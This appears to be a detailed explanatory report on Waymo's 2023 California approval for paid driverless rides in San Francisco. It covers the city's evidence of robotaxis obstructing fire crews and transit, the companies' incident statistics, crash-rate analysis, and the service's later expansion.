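# Waymo in San Francisco and the 2023 vote on paid driverless rides

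## How Waymo went from test cars to a service open to everyone

Waymo is the self-driving car company of Alphabet, Google's parent. In San Francisco it runs a driverless taxi service that passengers book through a phone app. On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry paying passengers in the state, voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and its rival Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour, with no limit on the number of cars. San Francisco's transport agencies, fire chief and police had asked the commission to wait or to attach conditions, mainly because driverless cars had been blocking buses and emergency crews.

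By the 2023 vote, Waymo had been driving in San Francisco for about fourteen years, and members of the public had already been taking free driverless rides in its cars since late 2022. The vote decided whether Waymo could charge for those rides. State commissioners made that decision because of how licensing powers are divided.

### Two state agencies, and a city with no permit to give

California splits the job of regulating self-driving cars, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether they may use public roads. In its application, the manufacturer describes the car's operational design domain, meaning the places, hours, speeds and weather in which the car can drive itself. It must also certify that it has tested the cars and considers them safe, write a plan telling police and fire crews how to deal with them, and show $5 million in insurance or a bond, according to the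 California DMV (2021). Much of this relies on the company's own statements, but the DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a permit. A company that wants to drive in a new area must ask the DMV again.

The CPUC licenses the passenger service. In the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), CPUC staff explain that because the DMV oversees road safety, the commission checks that the DMV permit is in order and otherwise focuses on passengers. An applicant for driverless service must file a passenger safety plan that covers how riders find the right car, how they reach a human during the trip, what the company does if someone outside turns hostile, and how all of this works for riders who cannot see or have trouble walking.

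The commission's permits turn on two things, whether a safety driver sits in the front seat and whether the company may take money. It created two pilot programmes in May 2018 and two deployment programmes in November 2020, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The CPUC (2022) defines the four permits this way:

- Drivered pilot: safety driver aboard, no fares.
- Driverless pilot: no safety driver, no fares.
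- Drivered deployment: safety driver aboard, fares.
- Driverless deployment: no safety driver, fares.

A pilot requires a DMV testing permit, and a deployment requires the DMV's more demanding deployment permit. The permits are roughly sequential, but a company can hold several at once. Waymo held the first three when it asked for the fourth.

San Francisco issues none of these permits. Its police can enforce the state vehicle code and local ordinances, and its agencies can send comments to the commission, as anyone can. The Los Angeles transport department asked for cities to have their own permitting power. In *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's application, the commission replied that state law gave it the authority over passenger carriers and that it would not delegate it. Airports are a partial exception, because a carrier needs an airport's authorization to serve it.

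A company applies through an advice letter, a short written procedure much narrower than a full rulemaking. Anyone may protest within 20 days, but only on limited grounds, such as a material error in the filing or a conflict with an existing order, and not because they object to the policy behind the rules. The commissioners vote on the first request for driverless deployment. Later changes normally go to staff, who check whether the new passenger safety plan meets existing rules.

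### From test cars to the application

Waymo says its first rides on public streets were in Palo Alto in 2009. The DMV authorized it to test with a safety driver in 2014 and authorized testing without one in October 2018. Quartz reports that Waymo began offering ride-hailing in San Francisco in February 2021, to employees only.

Waymo opened its Trusted Tester programme to San Francisco residents on August 24, 2021, after starting with a select few the week before (*Welcoming our first riders in San Francisco*, 2021). Volunteers could hail an electric Jaguar within an initial service area and were expected to give feedback on the ride. Every car had a safety driver on board, whom Waymo calls an "autonomous specialist".

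Waymo got permission to charge for rides quite early, but only with a safety driver in the car. The DMV issued deployment permits to Waymo and Cruise on September 30, 2021, and the CPUC issued them drivered deployment permits on February 28, 2022. From that day, Waymo could charge for rides in designated parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties at any hour, at speeds up to 65 miles per hour.

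Waymo took another month to remove that person, and even then did so only for staff. On March 21, 2022, Waymo (2022) announced that it was ready, after six months in which hundreds of residents had ridden as testers. Nine days later, a car with an empty driver's seat took an engineer to get coffee and then to work. *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022), a Waymo post, opens with that trip. The post gives only the month, but a report by Fortune (2022) dates the announcement in it to Wednesday, March 30.

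The CPUC (2022) granted Waymo a driverless pilot permit on November 18, which let it give free rides to any member of the public, at all hours, throughout San Francisco, in part of Daly City, and in several towns around Mountain View. Rumage (2022) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are About to Hit the Streets of San Francisco* that test passengers had by then taken more than 20,000 trips in the city since August 2021.

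The DMV also amended Waymo's deployment permit to cover driverless services. According to IoT World Today, Waymo could now charge for driverless deliveries but not for driverless passenger rides. To charge for rides, it needed approval from the CPUC, and it had to operate on public roads for 30 days before applying. It filed its advice letter on December 12, 2022.

Over the next eight months, commission staff extended the comment deadline to January 30, 2023, partly because two city transport agencies asked for more time, and circulated a draft approval on May 11. The commission then twice postponed a scheduled vote as opposition grew, Transport Topics reported.

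### What the vote changed

The August 10 vote changed very little in law. The CPUC (2023) listed what each company was already allowed to do that morning.

| Service in San Francisco | Waymo before | Cruise before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no safety driver | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours |
| Paid, safety driver aboard | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours |
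| Paid, no safety driver | Not permitted | Parts of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Whole city, all hours |

Cruise had reached the fourth permit first. It applied in November 2021 to run up to 30 cars on selected streets at night, staying out of heavy rain and fog, as the commission recounts in *Resolution TL-19137*, and won approval in June 2022. What it gained in August 2023, under the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), was the rest of the city and the rest of the day, at up to 35 miles per hour. Waymo went from no paid driverless rides at all to the full area and hours of its DMV approval, which also covered a portion of San Mateo County, roads with limits up to 65 miles per hour, and driving in rain and fog. (Cruise did not enjoy its new permission for long; it was off the streets before the year ended.)

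The companies operated on a smaller scale than their permits allowed. Before the vote, Waymo didn't charge for rides in San Francisco, and its service for the general public excluded the northeast of the city, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023), although by Waymo's count over a thousand riders could already use it throughout the city. Transport Topics reported that Waymo was using about 100 of its 250 available cars. Cruise ran 300 cars during the day, when rides had to be free, and 100 at night, when it could charge.

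In *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the city would struggle to explain why the decision was significant. Both companies could already send driverless cars anywhere at any hour, so the city would have to show how collecting fares would by itself make the service grow. The firm read the permits correctly, but its argument looks weaker as a forecast, because a company that gives every ride away loses more money with each car it adds, and fares ease that constraint. The commission had also declined to cap the fleet. San Francisco's agencies were worried about the number of cars on the street, and allowing fares could affect that number as much as changing where the cars may drive.

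### Opening the waitlist

On the day of the vote, Waymo said it would begin charging "in the coming weeks" and gradually admit new riders from a waitlist of more than 100,000 sign-ups. It was then giving over 10,000 public driverless rides a week in San Francisco and Phoenix combined. The company has since dated the start of its commercial operations in San Francisco to August 2023. If that refers to when it began charging fares, the first paying passengers rode within three weeks of the vote.

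Waymo ended the waitlist on June 25, 2024, and opened the service to anyone with the app. Nearly 300,000 people had signed up by then. Waymo described this as more than a quarter of the city's population, which slightly overstates the share of residents because the total includes commuters and visitors. Riders were taking "tens of thousands" of trips a week in San Francisco and more than 50,000 across the company's three urban areas. The combined figure was five times the one from the day of the vote, which covered one fewer urban area.

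About 30 percent of Waymo rides in San Francisco went to local businesses. In a company survey, 36 percent of riders said they had used Waymo to connect with other transport such as BART, the regional rail system, or Muni, the city's buses and trams. The survey does not show how many of the other trips replaced a bus ride.

### Down the Peninsula and beyond

The CPUC has approved three expansions of Waymo's territory since 2023, each through staff review. In this process, the DMV approves a wider operational design domain, Waymo files a revised passenger safety plan, and commission staff check the plan.

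The first expansion, which commission staff approved on March 1, 2024, added parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. Several opponents asked the commissioners to review the approval, and the commissioners upheld it on June 20, five days before the waitlist ended. The second expansion, approved on May 19, 2025, extended the service area south to San José. The CPUC (2025) received 23 letters in support of it and no protests.

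The third expansion was much larger. On November 21, 2025, the DMV cleared Waymo for the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The CPUC's staff took until August 14, 2026 to approve the matching passenger service, along with a new vehicle, the Ojai. They had paused their review in May to ask Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about protecting riders when something disrupts the whole service.

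San Francisco's agencies, which had protested the 2022 application, did not protest this one, but San Diego's transit agency did. It feared that the cars would block its buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, and complained that local governments had no say over where the cars go. Staff gave much the same answer the commission had given San Francisco three years earlier. They said that the DMV is responsible for road safety, that local control is a policy question for a rulemaking, and that an advice letter is the wrong place to address either.

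Waymo's permit covers a larger area than its service. The company said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego while it continued to validate its technology in Sacramento (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). It began carrying public riders in San Diego that September, when it put its total at 14 cities (*Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa*, 2026). In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles across five regions, including the Bay Area, within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

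The service had also expanded to airport trips and freeways. Waymo suspended freeway service for more than two months in mid-2026 after trouble in construction zones, and in November the DMV ordered the cars off California's freeways, as KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown that put the San Francisco fleet, the largest of any region, at more than 1,200 cars serving over 860 square kilometres on September 1, 2026. That area is roughly seven times the size of the city proper, so the cars are spread much more thinly than they would be within the city alone.

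The best figures for rides are statewide. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses CPUC data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50 percent more than a year before. The public data omits trip counts by neighbourhood, so the Bay Area's share can only be guessed. Bloomberg counted over 900 cars in Los Angeles. If rides divide between the two regions roughly as the cars do, the Bay Area accounts for about 200,000 a week.

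## The city's case for waiting: blocked fire engines, police scenes and transit

After the vote, Waymo could decide how fast to add cars, hours and neighbourhoods within its permits. San Francisco's agencies had wanted the commission to keep that decision. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs Muni, and two other local bodies protested Waymo's application in January 2023. They wrote that they did "not oppose" a paid Waymo service, and they credited the company with having sought the city's advice for several years. They objected to a blanket approval because it would let Waymo alone set the service area, hours and fleet size.

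Four months later, the city was less friendly. In January, most of the incidents people had reported to the city involved Cruise, and it had few records about Waymo. The SFMTA told the commission in a May 31 letter that this had changed. The letter also called the cars a "developmental technology that is not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment", as quoted in Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*.

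### Growth in steps

The city wanted the commission to approve a limited service, measure how the cars performed, and allow the next expansion only if the results were good enough. In June, the SFMTA asked that robotaxis stay out of downtown and run only in designated areas outside the rush hours of 7 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 7 p.m., according to Jalopnik's *Two Waymo Cars Block San Francisco Traffic Again*. It also wanted the companies to stop filing their data confidentially. Julia Friedlander, who managed the agency's automated driving policy, explained why at a commission workshop that month. In *San Francisco Near Term Priority Metrics & Data Uses*, Friedlander (2023) argued that the reports companies already had to file could not show how many hazards the cars caused, how often, or with what effect.

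The weak point of the proposal was the benchmark. The county's transport planning body, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2023), summed up the policy in a presentation as "Expand only if performance benchmarks met", but the benchmarks still had to be defined. In August, Friedlander suggested to the commissioners that the test should be whether the number of fire department complaints went down and stayed down. A raw total is a poor test, since it can rise with the size of the fleet even while each car improves. A rate per mile would have been better, but the city needed figures that the companies had kept confidential to calculate one. The SFCTA later expanded the policy into five stages, which start with a safety driver and end with unrestricted driverless service, with the limits on area, fleet and hours loosening along the way.

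### What the city had counted

On August 7, three days before the vote, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma brought the companies and the emergency services together for an afternoon of questions. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said she was not against the technology and could see the appeal of cars that don't speed or drive drunk. But according to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), she told the commissioners that the cars were "not ready for prime time" because they were interfering with her department's work.

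The smaller of the city's two figures was 55, the number of written reports in which members of the San Francisco Fire Department (SFFD) described a driverless car interfering with them in 2023. Firefighters first used a general "Unusual Occurrence" form. By June they had filed so many that the department renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site. The slides for the hearing gave the figure as about 50, but Nicholson corrected it as she spoke because five more reports had come in over the weekend.

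*CPUC Status Conference*, the city's slides by Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), gives the larger number, almost 600 incidents of every kind since driverless service began. The SFMTA explained that the city compiled the list from 911 calls, staff reports, news stories and social media. Some of the cars had stopped in a traffic lane or let passengers out in a dangerous spot. Others drove erratically, responded slowly to an officer directing traffic, or obstructed street works. June had the highest monthly total of 2023.

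Some of the complaints on this list were incomplete and others were duplicates, as Mission Local noted, and witnesses often couldn't tell a Waymo from a Cruise. Complaints rose during 2023, but both companies were also driving more and their cars were getting more attention, so the rise doesn't show that any given car was behaving worse.

The city nonetheless called the 600 "likely a fraction" of the real total, and it had a decent argument. The list included only incidents that someone had reported, the companies published no count of their own, and state rules did not require one. At the hearing, Cruise said that city personnel had called its emergency line more than 240 times since January. Darius Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, had 55 written reports covering both companies, and concluded that he was seeing "the tip of the iceberg". The comparison is loose,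 since a call doesn't necessarily mean a crew was blocked, and some of the callers may have worked for other departments. But it suggests that firefighters often dealt with a car without filing a report.

Transit came up less that afternoon because Shiroma had called the meeting about emergency services, but it was important in the city's filings. Trams cannot steer around a stopped car the way buses sometimes can. The commission conceded in its own draft approval for Cruise that unplanned stops, in which a car halts where it obstructs others, "interfere with public transit", and the SFMTA quoted the passage back to it. The city also cited a crash on March 23, 2023, when a Cruise car ran into the back of a 60-foot articulated Muni bus. Cruise changed its software two days later and then filed a safety recall. Muni has more than 300 articulated vehicles, so avoiding them is a basic requirement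 for driving in San Francisco.

### Inside the fire department's reports

The department sorted its reports under five headings, two for cars that stopped in the wrong place and three for cars that drove where they shouldn't. Mission Local published all 55 and summarised 15 that stood out. Those 15 fall under the headings roughly like this, though a few would fit under more than one:

| What the car did | Cruise | Waymo | Company not named |
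|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the way of a crew heading to an emergency | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stopped in front of a fire station | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Hit, or nearly hit, people or equipment | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Drove into a working emergency scene | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Drove unpredictably near a scene | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 1 |

Reporters chose these cases because they were striking, so the split between the companies may not hold for the full 55. Waymo's six cases are still notable because Cruise told the commissioners that it had driven about ten times as many driverless miles in the city as all other companies combined. If that is even roughly right, the city had grounds to complain in May that Waymo was no longer the company with few incidents.

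The reported incidents also differ a lot in seriousness. On January 22, a Cruise car kept advancing toward firefighters and their hoses as they fought a fire on Hayes Street. One firefighter yelled at it twice, banged on the hood, and smashed a window to make it stop. On July 14, a Cruise car stood at Post and Larkin streets, outside a burning apartment building full of people, blocking both of the places where a truck could have set up its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, but the car did not move.

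The best-known Waymo case is from February 9, at an explosion and fire in the Sunset District in which Nicholson believed someone had died. A Waymo with nobody inside crept toward a charged hose, one full of pressurized water. Kerr's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* describes a police body-camera recording in which an officer decides to light a flare to keep the car off the hose. The officers got the car into park and waited for Waymo to collect it. The car seems never to have touched the hose, so the harm was that it took police officers' time and attention at a major fire.

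Waymo cars twice blocked Engine 2 from leaving its station on Powell Street. On June 5, the engine was responding to a "Code 3" call, the most urgent kind, and the car took more than two minutes to move. On June 7, it took more than eight minutes. On August 5, a Waymo stopped between a fire engine and a burning car near the Legion of Honor museum, and firefighters had to carry a charged hose around it. Luttropp described the incident to the commissioners two days later without naming the company, and said he wouldn't have wanted to be a passenger in that car.

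Shiroma pointed out that none of the incidents had injured anyone, and the city did not dispute this. It treated the reports as what the SFMTA called "leading indicators", warnings that appear before injuries occur. Nicholson argued that delays matter because a fire can double in size in a minute, and when a car blocks an engine in, the department has to send another from further away. That is plausible, and it is easy to imagine a worse outcome at the apartment building on July 14. But nobody at the hearing could point to anyone harmed by a delay, and the city was asking the commission to act on the risk.

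### Why a crew cannot simply move the car

Human drivers also block fire engines. Ariel Wolf, counsel for the self-driving industry's trade association, complained that no one had counted how often they do. That is true, and it means the 55 reports have no baseline. The city answered that a crew can deal with a human driver in seconds, with eye contact or a wave.

A May 9 report describes a fire truck that was backing into its station on Webster Street when a Waymo stopped behind it. A firefighter pounded on the Waymo's window until it rolled down, then leaned in and called the Waymo attendant. The attendant said that the firefighter had no way to move the car and that the attendant couldn't move it from the office either. The window rolled up while they were still talking. The fire truck eventually drove around the block so that the Waymo could leave.

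The crew first has to contact Waymo. The company prints a code on both sides of its cars that dials its response line when scanned with a phone. Luttropp said firefighters generally don't carry phones and don't want to take one into water or a hazardous area.

The person who answers works in remote assistance and cannot drive the car. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told the commission's judge that signals take time to travel in both directions, so an order to brake might arrive too late. Remote staff therefore suggest actions, such as a U-turn or a path around the obstacle, and the car's software decides whether the suggestion is safe to follow. This makes sense for a car moving in traffic, but when a car is parked across a station door, the person who understands the problem can't overrule the software that caused it. Cruise had much the same arrangement. When the city and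 the companies reviewed a sample of incidents together, both companies also found that their remote staff had made mistakes.

If suggestions fail, the company can switch the car to manual mode and let someone at the scene drive it. Both companies said they could now authorise a firefighter or police officer to do this, and firefighters did move the Waymo on August 5. But the switch isn't quick. On June 7 the crew had reached a Waymo employee remotely, and getting the car into manual mode took the eight minutes. Nicholson said, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," and Waymo agreed that driving its cars was never the crew's responsibility.

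The last resort is to wait for company staff to arrive. Waymo said its staff took about 10 minutes on average and sometimes only two.

Police officers directing traffic had a similar problem, because an officer can't leave an intersection to talk to a remote adviser about one car. Commander Nicole Jones of the San Francisco Police Department was thinking ahead to November, when a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders would bring motorcades through the city on routes the police would not know in advance. She expected a driver to obey her commands immediately.

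The police could also do little afterwards. A human driver who fails to yield to a fire engine faces a $490 fine and a point on their licence. Friedlander said California law required officers to hand a ticket for a moving violation to the person in the driver's seat, and these cars had no one there. The city could issue parking tickets. Waymo's lawyer replied that the company had received and paid a citation for obstruction, and Cruise offered to work with legislators on the gap in the law.

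### The companies' figures

Both companies answered the charges with counts of stopped cars that someone had to recover at the scene. Cruise called these "vehicle retrieval events". Waymo used its own definition of an "unexpected stop", which covered cars recovered by emergency crews as well as by company staff. They gave these figures to the CPUC at the hearing:

| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
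| Period in 2023 | January 1 to July 18 | January 1 to June 30 |
| Retrievals | 177 | 58 |
| Trips included | All driverless driving (26 events had a passenger aboard) | Trips serving public riders only |
| Driverless miles in the city | Almost 2.1 million | "Hundreds of thousands" |
| Time to resolve | 14 minutes | About 10 minutes on average |
| Events with emergency crews present | 2 | 4 |

Cruise's figures work out to one retrieval for about every 11,500 miles. The company also gave a lower rate for retrievals with a passenger aboard, one per 79,000 miles. But it calculated that rate by dividing all of its driverless miles by the 26 events with passengers, when it should have used only the miles it drove with passengers, so the true rate for passenger trips must have been higher.

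Waymo gave its mileage only as "hundreds of thousands." If that means between 200,000 and just under a million miles, its rate was between one retrieval per 3,400 miles and one per 17,000. Cruise's rate is within that range. If Cruise was right that it drove ten times as far as everyone else, Waymo's rate would be near one per 3,400 miles, but that relies on a competitor's estimate.

Even with the mileage, the two companies' counts would not be comparable. Waymo left out cars driving without a public rider, and counted a stop only if its location would have surprised other road users. Cruise counted all its driverless cars, and many of its retrievals had little to do with traffic. About 54 percent came from product faults, such as trouble with doors, windows or tablets, and 22 percent from hostile members of the public, including people who slashed tyres. The closest comparison is between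 Waymo's 58 stops and Cruise's 26 retrievals with passengers, which makes Waymo look worse. Both companies said they had compiled the numbers quickly and had not fully checked them.

The city's main objection was that retrievals were the wrong thing to count. Friedlander told the commissioners that the city and the companies had recently met to review a handful of the incidents that worried the fire department, and none had been recorded as a retrieval. A car that blocks an engine for a minute and then drives off isn't counted as one. ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco* reports that, according to city officials, including such stops made the total much higher. In one case from the fire department's reports, a driverless car trapped a crew inside Station 36 on May 4 while they were trying to answer a call. They couldn't move the car, and it drove away by itself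 as they were backing the truck in again. Friedlander also said that many of the cars that had affected fire crews were empty, and Waymo's count excluded empty cars.

Cruise also said that its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times in the same period, that they had got through 98 to 99 percent of them unaided, and that remote assistance had resolved all but 17 of the rest. The city accepted that the cars usually coped. But the remaining one or two percent amounted to roughly 8 to 17 encounters a day in which a car needed human help near an emergency, and Cruise's figures did not show how long crews had waited. Luttropp said that when his department asked a car to move immediately, it did not mean in 30 seconds or in 14 minutes.

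The companies and the city gave seemingly conflicting accounts of whether things were improving. Waymo said that its retrievals per mile in June were 80 percent below the level earlier in the year, and Cruise said that its rate had fallen to one per 30,000 miles that month. The city considered June the worst month yet. Both can be true if the companies were adding miles faster than the cars were improving. The city cared so much about fleet size because emergency services have to deal with the total number of incidents.

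### Training, and who should adapt to whom

In response, Waymo also pointed to its training for police and firefighters. Rob Patrick, a former police officer who led the company's work with emergency services, said his team had trained more than 900 San Francisco police officers and firefighters, in sessions of either 90 minutes or 20 to 30 minutes. The two departments had about 1,800 members each. Cruise had also run sessions but had not recorded attendance.

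Luttropp thanked both companies but said that the courses taught the wrong thing. When the cars first appeared, his department assumed that they would get out of the way as promised, so it asked to learn how to cut passengers out of a wrecked electric car without electrocuting anyone. It now wanted the cars to learn to recognise caution tape, cones and fallen wires, obey spoken commands, and stay out of a zone around each emergency. Jones added that 41 companies held licences of some kind in California, and that her officers could not memorise a separate procedure and phone number for each. Only two of the 41 were carrying passengers without a driver at the time, so her concern was about the future, but it was reasonable to raise it before a vote with no cap on numbers.

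Waymo said it was already working on much of this list. When one of its cars found a closed road, it could warn the rest of the fleet in under a minute. Margines said that, judging by simulations, many of the incidents the city had raised would not happen again with the current software. Luttropp had just received five new reports in a weekend and was not persuaded.

Luttropp also said that the improvements in communication the companies described that afternoon were a week or two old and had all come after the commission announced its meetings. Patrick disputed this, saying that he had been asking the city for meetings since 2021 and had found them hard to get, and that Waymo's training video dated from 2022. Friedlander's account supports Luttropp, at least on the incidents. Both companies had assured her that they already knew about all the cases from the past six months, yet neither had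 brought them to the city.

Nicholson feared that full approval would leave the companies with no incentive to work with her department, which was the city's best reason for wanting conditions before the vote. Friedlander made the same point in economic terms. Waymo and Cruise were competing for riders, who are not affected when an empty car holds up a fire engine on another street. She argued that only the commission could make the companies also compete to cause less disruption, by letting the less disruptive one grow first.

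## The case for approval and the commission's reasons

Only the city formally protested Waymo's application. The Los Angeles transport department and the California Transit Association wrote to express concern, and 38 organisations and politicians wrote in support, by the CPUC's count. The supporters argued that the service would do good, but the commission approved the application because it found that Waymo had met the rules.

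### What the supporters hoped for

Some supporters of Waymo, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and Safe Kids Worldwide, cared mainly about crashes. A computer doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, so a driverless taxi should crash less often than a human driver does. On that view, delay leaves more people exposed to human drivers.

Others spoke for people who cannot drive. The American Council of the Blind, the Blinded Veterans Association and the Epilepsy Foundation of Northern California wrote in, as did groups serving older people, such as Self-Help for the Elderly. For someone who is blind, or who has lost a licence because of seizures, a driverless taxi offers a way to cross town without relying on a relative or a stranger to drive.

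Business groups, including the San Francisco Chamber of Commerce and the Golden Gate Restaurant Association, expected economic benefits. The toy charity of Local 798, the city firefighters' union, also sent a letter of support. Months later, the fire chief told the commission that the cars weren't ready.

These letters are decent evidence that many people wanted the service, but weak evidence about how the cars drove. A restaurant association has no special knowledge of how driverless cars behave around fire hoses, and the Autonomous Vehicles Industry Association represents companies that stood to gain from approval.

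Disability groups were also divided. San Francisco's Mayor's Office on Disability joined the city's protest. In a later filing, San Francisco (2023) cited letters and testimony from Senior and Disability Action, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, the California Council of the Blind and several individuals. According to the city, these groups and individuals were interested in using the cars but worried about the lack of accessibility rules and about whether the cars could recognise disabled pedestrians. No rule required Waymo to provide cars that people could enter in a wheelchair. An ordinary Jaguar is very useful to a blind person who can walk to the kerb, but someone who can't leave a power wheelchair can't ride in it and still has to cross streets where the cars drive.

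### How the commission reasoned

The commission judged the application against rules it had adopted in November 2020, before driverless taxis were running in San Francisco. The rules required a complete application and a reasonable passenger safety plan. Staff found that Waymo had submitted all the required documents, including the DMV permit and a plan for telling passengers that the car had no driver and getting their consent. They liked the safety plan, particularly the signals on the car's roof that help riders find it and warn other road users that someone is getting in or out.

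The 2020 rules set no minimum standard for performance, so no number of blocked fire engines would by itself disqualify Waymo. The commissioners had decided at the time to collect reports from the companies and to reconsider targets once the industry was more mature.

When the city asked for limits, the commission replied that the DMV judges whether a car can drive itself safely and had already approved all of San Francisco at all hours, so the commission would neither narrow that approval nor cap the fleet. This reasoning is more convincing for hours and streets than for fleet size. The DMV's expertise in driving software helps it judge whether a car can handle Market Street at noon, but doesn't settle whether the city can cope with a thousand such cars.

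Staff also reclassified the city's protest as a "response" because it objected to the policy behind the rules, and said the city's proposals belonged in a rulemaking. They added that approval was not final because any new rules would apply to Waymo's existing permit, and the commission could change, suspend or revoke that permit. The commission's permit would also lapse automatically if the DMV suspended its own.

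Despite approving the application, the commission agreed with much of the city's complaint. It formally found that unplanned stops, mistakes at rail crossings and pickups in a traffic lane create hazards and sometimes break the vehicle code. It was most concerned about light rail, because San Francisco has more than 400 crossings where a car has to interpret a stop or yield sign and predict what the train will do.

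In comments filed on May 31, San Francisco (2023) described a Waymo that drove into a construction site in January and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. In May, another drove along a transit-only lane on Mission Street, past a sign requiring a right turn. Reports naming Waymo rose from 5 in January to 34 in March, then fell to 30 in April.

The commission answered that "these anecdotes" were not robust enough to change its conclusions. This was a reasonable objection, given the gaps in the city's list. But the companies had better data, and the commission had begun work on new reporting rules only in May. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that state regulators had sometimes helped keep such information private. When someone requested Waymo's crash data in 2021, the DMV invited the company to seek a court order blocking the release of full crash reports.

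### Two crashes in 1.9 million miles

The commission and the city also disagreed about Waymo's crash record. In its draft approval, the commission wrote that Waymo had "a good safety record" and that its driverless cars had been in no injury collisions in California, according to federal data up to mid-March 2023. San Francisco objected that the commission hadn't explained how it would tell a good record from a bad one. The SFCTA then tried its own calculation.

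From June to November 2022, Waymo's cars drove up to 1,922,825 miles and were involved in two collisions with injuries. At that mileage, the rate was 104 injury collisions per 100 million miles. The national average for 2021 was 80 injuries per 100 million miles, so the city put Waymo's rate at about 1.3 times the average. The city called the analysis preliminary and urged the commission to get expert help.

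Two crashes are far too few to support that conclusion. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. A count of two then gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.24 to 7.2 expected crashes over that distance, or about 13 to 376 per 100 million miles. Waymo's underlying rate could therefore have been anywhere from a sixth of the national average to more than four times that average. At the national rate, 1.9 million miles would produce about 1.5 events on average, and two or more about 45 percent of the time by chance alone. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 52 per 100 million miles, and the same method would have made it look safer than the average driver.

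The commission's figure of zero has the same problem. The national rate is one injury per 1.25 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless cars did better than that, Waymo would have needed about 3.7 million driverless miles without an injury. It reported only "hundreds of thousands" in San Francisco for the first half of 2023, a distance that average drivers could easily cover without hurting anyone.

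The commission raised several other objections to the city's number:

- The city hadn't adjusted for the kind of road. The national average includes rural roads and freeways, and dense city streets probably produce more crashes per mile, so this correction would likely help Waymo.
- Both crashes happened with a safety driver aboard, so they didn't contradict the claim about driverless cars. The software was driving in both cases, though, so they are still relevant to how well it drives.
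- The city had ignored the circumstances. In June 2022, by Waymo's account, a car swerved around a merging Waymo into a lane that a pickup truck occupied. The Waymo touched nothing, and the company learned of the alleged injuries from an insurance claim. In July, a car hit a Waymo from behind as it waited at a red arrow, then drove off. The test driver reported back pain.

The details make it hard to blame Waymo for the July crash, but excluding such crashes only from Waymo's total would make Waymo look safer than it was, because the national average includes people hurt in crashes they did nothing to cause. The city's comparison also favored Waymo in one respect, because it compared the number of Waymo collisions with a national count of injured people, and one collision can injure several.

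Commissioner John Reynolds said on the day of the vote that there wasn't yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, according to the CPUC's announcement. He seems to have been right, which is hard to reconcile with the resolution's reliance on Waymo's good safety record. There was even less evidence on fatal crashes. In its later request for a stay, San Francisco (2023) quoted Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars. He said the companies had one to three million miles of experience each, while human drivers go at least 100 million miles between deaths.

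### The vote

After two postponements, the commissioners met on August 10. The hearing ran for more than six hours, hundreds of people spoke, and opponents appeared to slightly outnumber supporters, according to a report in The Verge that SiliconANGLE (2023) cited. The commissioners then voted 3 to 1 to approve both companies' applications.

Commission president Alice Reynolds and commissioners Darcie Houck and John Reynolds made up the majority, and all three said the companies had satisfied the existing rules. Houck, the most cautious of the three, asked staff to report back in three months with options for limiting the number of cars or suspending the programmes if the cars were causing more obstructions, especially for emergency crews. Staff said they could report by mid-November but were still working out what data to require.

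Genevieve Shiroma, who had called the August 7 hearing and was overseeing the work on new data rules, voted no. She wanted to wait until November 1. She disagreed that the city's reports were only anecdotes, called the finding of a good safety record "short-sighted", and wanted a better explanation of why the incidents kept happening.

She asked for a modest delay of less than three months. It would have made little difference to riders, who could already use both companies' cars free of charge. It would have given the companies time to explain specific failures and the commission time to put the fire department's evidence on the formal record, though it wouldn't have settled the crash question, which needed millions more miles of driving.

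John Reynolds had been a lawyer at Cruise before he joined the commission, and critics objected to him voting on his former employer's permit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, he replied that he had recused himself from decisions on autonomous vehicles for a year after his appointment and would no longer do so. His stated reasons matched those of the other two commissioners who backed approval, so they are not evidence of favouritism. Still, a year is a short recusal for a former company lawyer, and without him only two of the five commissioners would have backed approval.

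### The city's challenge

On August 16, the city asked the commission to suspend Waymo's new permission while the city prepared a full challenge. It argued that a pause would do Waymo little harm, because the company could go on testing and keep its existing cars on the road. For the same reason, a pause would have slowed Waymo's growth but would not have stopped its existing cars from blocking fire stations.

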